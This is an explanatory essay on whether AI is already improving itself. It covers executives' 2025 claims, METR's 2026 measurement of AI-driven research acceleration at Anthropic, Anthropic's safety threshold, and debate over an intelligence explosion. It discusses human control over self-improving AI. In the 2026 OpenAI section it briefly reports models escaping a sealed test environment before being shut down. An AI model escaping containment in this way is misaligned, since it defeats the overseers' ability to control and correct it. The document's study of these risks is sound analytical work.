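On 10 June 2025 Altman published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (The event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return, and "takeoff" is a common name for a rapid rise in AI's abilities.) In the more careful central passage, he said that existing tools would help people build better AI systems. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" while acknowledging that it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously.

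Many readers saw the claim without the qualification. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* said that Altman had claimed AI was already rewriting its own code. He had denied that it was, and the article itself explained that he meant researchers using AI tools. Fortune (2025) also explained this, and added that a growing number of researchers were in fact trying to get AI to improve its own code.

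Altman's evidence was that scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times as productive. This was weak evidence because people are bad at judging such gains, as the programmers in METR's early-2025 trial were. Altman also imagined doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, but presented that as a possibility.

He described a second loop, in which the money AI earns pays for more data centres to run more AI. That loop can speed up progress, but it depends on investors and builders, so it is part of the economy rather than the AI system.

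Altman once called the prospect of self-improving AI "really scary" and said that OpenAI was not pursuing it. The forum post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn't plan to do recursive self improvement* quotes these remarks from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*.

### Zuckerberg in July

Zuckerberg made the boldest of the three claims about his own company. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta memo dated 30 July 2025, he wrote that over the previous few months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and wrote that superintelligence was in sight. He gave no examples or figures.

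He repeated the passage nearly word for word that day in his prepared remarks to investors, which are in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). The many figures about AI in those remarks concern Meta's products. Better recommendations had raised time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6%, and a new advertising model had raised sales through adverts. Susan Li, the finance chief, said Meta was also using its language model Llama to help sort bug reports, and that such reports had fallen by roughly 30% in ten months in some parts of Facebook.

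The example of self-improvement on the call also concerned Facebook. According to The Fifth Person, an investment website that summarised the call, Meta was using Llama 4 to build autonomous agents that help improve the Facebook algorithm that decides which posts people see. This is a use of AI to improve another AI system, since the algorithm is built on machine learning. But choosing posts better does not make Llama better at writing code, so the agents were not improving the model they ran on.

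Meta was relying on people to build its next language models. On the same call, Zuckerberg introduced the leaders of a new laboratory and said he had spent much of the quarter recruiting researchers for the work.

### The four questions, and the reaction in 2025

| Question | Schmidt | Altman | Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What did AI change? | some of the code that AI laboratories use in research | how fast scientists and AI researchers work | the program that chooses posts on Facebook |
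| Who chose the goal and the score? | the laboratories' researchers | the researchers | Meta |
| Did the result improve the improver? | perhaps, through the next model | perhaps, through the next model | no |
| What evidence was there of continuing gains? | none | scientists' own impressions | none |

Google had published much stronger evidence that May, when it reported that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. The phrase "slow for now, but undeniable" would have fairly described that result.

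Some observers thought the executives had a point. Mike Proulx, a research director at the consultancy Forrester, told The Independent that the AI race differed from earlier technology races because AI "helps to accelerate itself". At the workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on, also held that July, experts disagreed about how likely a rapid, AI-driven acceleration was but agreed that increasing automation of AI research could bring a "major strategic surprise".

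*The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (prinz, 2026) said in January 2026 that people had generally taken such claims to mean only that AI was improving quickly. It argued that Altman's claim, at least, should be taken more seriously.

None of this could settle the matter, because the laboratories published almost nothing about how fast their research was going.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

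Much better evidence came on 5 November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though it covers only Anthropic, not Altman's or Zuckerberg's company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

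The main measurement uses AECI, which combines many benchmarks into one score and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
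| other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not other choices such as which models to include. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the second row comes from changing the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another, and that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

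METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

A single jump can also look like a lasting acceleration. If a score normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds another 12, that year's rise is 27 points, 1.8 times the usual pace, even if the next year's rise is 15 again. Claude Mythos, a new and more capable line of Anthropic models that appeared in 2026, could have caused such a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a one-time jump was a reasonable reading of the models Anthropic had released, but that the scores of its unreleased models rule it out. dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph, found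 in *dprkay's Shortform* that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one.

There is good evidence of some acceleration, but the size of the speedup is uncertain. The evidence also comes from tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers. METR was unsure how performance on such tasks related to broader, messier work, and Anthropic's models were close to the top scores on many of the benchmarks.

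### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Laboratories can speed up without AI doing research, for example by hiring or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of computing used to train a model) did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

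On a simple reading of these figures, Anthropic was improving its models 90% faster than before, and AI accounted for about 70 percentage points of that increase. Without AI's help, the pace would still have risen by about 20%.

The people METR interviewed disagreed about the causes. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because few people answered it.

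Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

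METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it could disclose where a redaction mattered. It also reported that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These safeguards make deliberate flattery unlikely, but they can't replace the missing evidence. The rise in benchmark scores is better supported than AI's share of the credit, which is an informed opinion.

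All three executives made their claims before October 2025, during the period METR used as its baseline for normal progress. AI's contribution to research at Anthropic in the spring of 2025 had not yet produced the acceleration that METR later measured, and other causes probably explain much of the first part of that acceleration. Altman's claim has held up best, because he described people using AI to build better AI, and that is what sped up. But two years of progress in one year is far short of the decade in a year that he had imagined.

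### Anthropic's threshold

The figure of two matters for another reason. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out. The company meets it when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects its overall progress to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
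2. The cause is plausibly AI doing AI research, rather than more computing or other resources.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just under two and it added that the figure might plausibly be above two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

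In early November Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

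The dispute is partly about the baseline. METR compared the last year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI had a significant effect. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic, twice that period's pace would be less than the policy requires.

### OpenAI and Google in 2026

OpenAI no longer says it is avoiding self-improvement. Noam Brown, a researcher there, has said that getting models to do AI research is by far the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell. Brown was describing a goal. No outside assessment like METR's exists for OpenAI.

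Altman's idea of a singularity had become harder to test. In July, Fortune (2026) described him as believing that the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life still seems normal. If so, normal daily life isn't evidence against his claim. The article also discussed OpenAI models that had escaped a sealed test environment. One critic told Fortune that they were still pursuing a task set by people, whereas the singularity would require AI to be "setting its own goals". OpenAI was also able to shut the models down.

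Google's nearest equivalent was Kavukcuoglu's remark, which concerned AI that helps scientists with parts of their work.

### Acceleration with people in charge, and a closed loop

METR found that AI was helping people do research faster. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

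One way to tell the two arrangements apart is to ask what would happen if the people stopped coming to work. In a closed loop, development of the next model would continue. At Anthropic in late 2026, agents would presumably have finished the experiments they were running, but nobody would have been there to decide which results mattered and what the next model should be. Anthropic wrote of engineering in its June report that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method." It found large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals in both engineering and research.

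The difference between human-directed acceleration and a closed loop affects speed as well as control. While people supply essential steps, the speed of their decisions limits progress, however quickly AI does the rest. That limit loosens as AI takes over more decisions, so there may be no clear moment when one becomes the other. But doubling the pace of research does not by itself show that the transition is near, because people with better tools could reach the same speed.

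### The dispute over whether an explosion has begun

Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the laboratories, and supports this with a calculation:

1. Progress comes from more computing and from better methods, which get more out of the same chips. Suppose each has been adding one unit a year. If computing still adds one, doubling the total from two to four requires methods to add three, so they must improve three times as fast.
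2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the speed of discovery is the square root of the two multiplied together. With the same computing, going three times as fast requires nine times as much work.
3. Each new method is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more work. After several months of acceleration, Cotra puts the current figure at about ten times.

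This is close to the 12 times that staff had estimated in polls, but the polls were too informal to confirm it. The answer also depends heavily on using a square root. If work counted for 70% of discovery and computing for 30%, tripling the pace would take less than five times as much work. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

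Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, had argued the opposite six weeks before METR's assessment. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But he estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away, because keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and new ideas get harder to find.

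The opening section describes a chain of improvements in which each gain is *k* times the previous one. A loop that weak would have a *k* of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so an improvement worth 10 points would lead to only about 1 to 2.5 more points through the loop.

Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's findings are evidence against this. His main argument still holds, because a laboratory can work twice as fast with AI and still need more people and chips every year to keep going. Cotra and Naam agree that ideas get harder to find and that AI may have to keep getting better just to maintain the pace. They differ over whether each new model will speed up research by more than the extra difficulty slows it down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next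 year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the gains will compound. Naam says that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed.

Salvaggio objects to what METR measured. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks consist of such problems, so high scores are to be expected and do not show that models are getting better at the other things research requires. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions of papers submitted to a major conference but not yet published. The papers' own researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents were good at the engineering, but they responded poorly to feedback and kept pursuing an approach after it had clearly failed.

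He also argues that copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, so a closed system of them would be like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This objection is stronger against models that learn only from their own opinions than against agents that run experiments, because an experiment can give a result that no copy expected. But somebody must still notice that the result matters, and the agents in the conference experiment were bad at that.

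METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, so it would accept part of this criticism. Salvaggio's argument weakens the inference from faster research to research without people, but it does not refute the acceleration, because programming and running experiments are well-specified tasks that take up much of a researcher's time.

Those who expected little from AI in 2026 were also wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who correctly judged in 2025 that Amodei's forecast about code had failed, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

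The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio quotes, wrote in November 2026 that AI as good as the best people at AI research was "a couple of months away", which would mean early 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.
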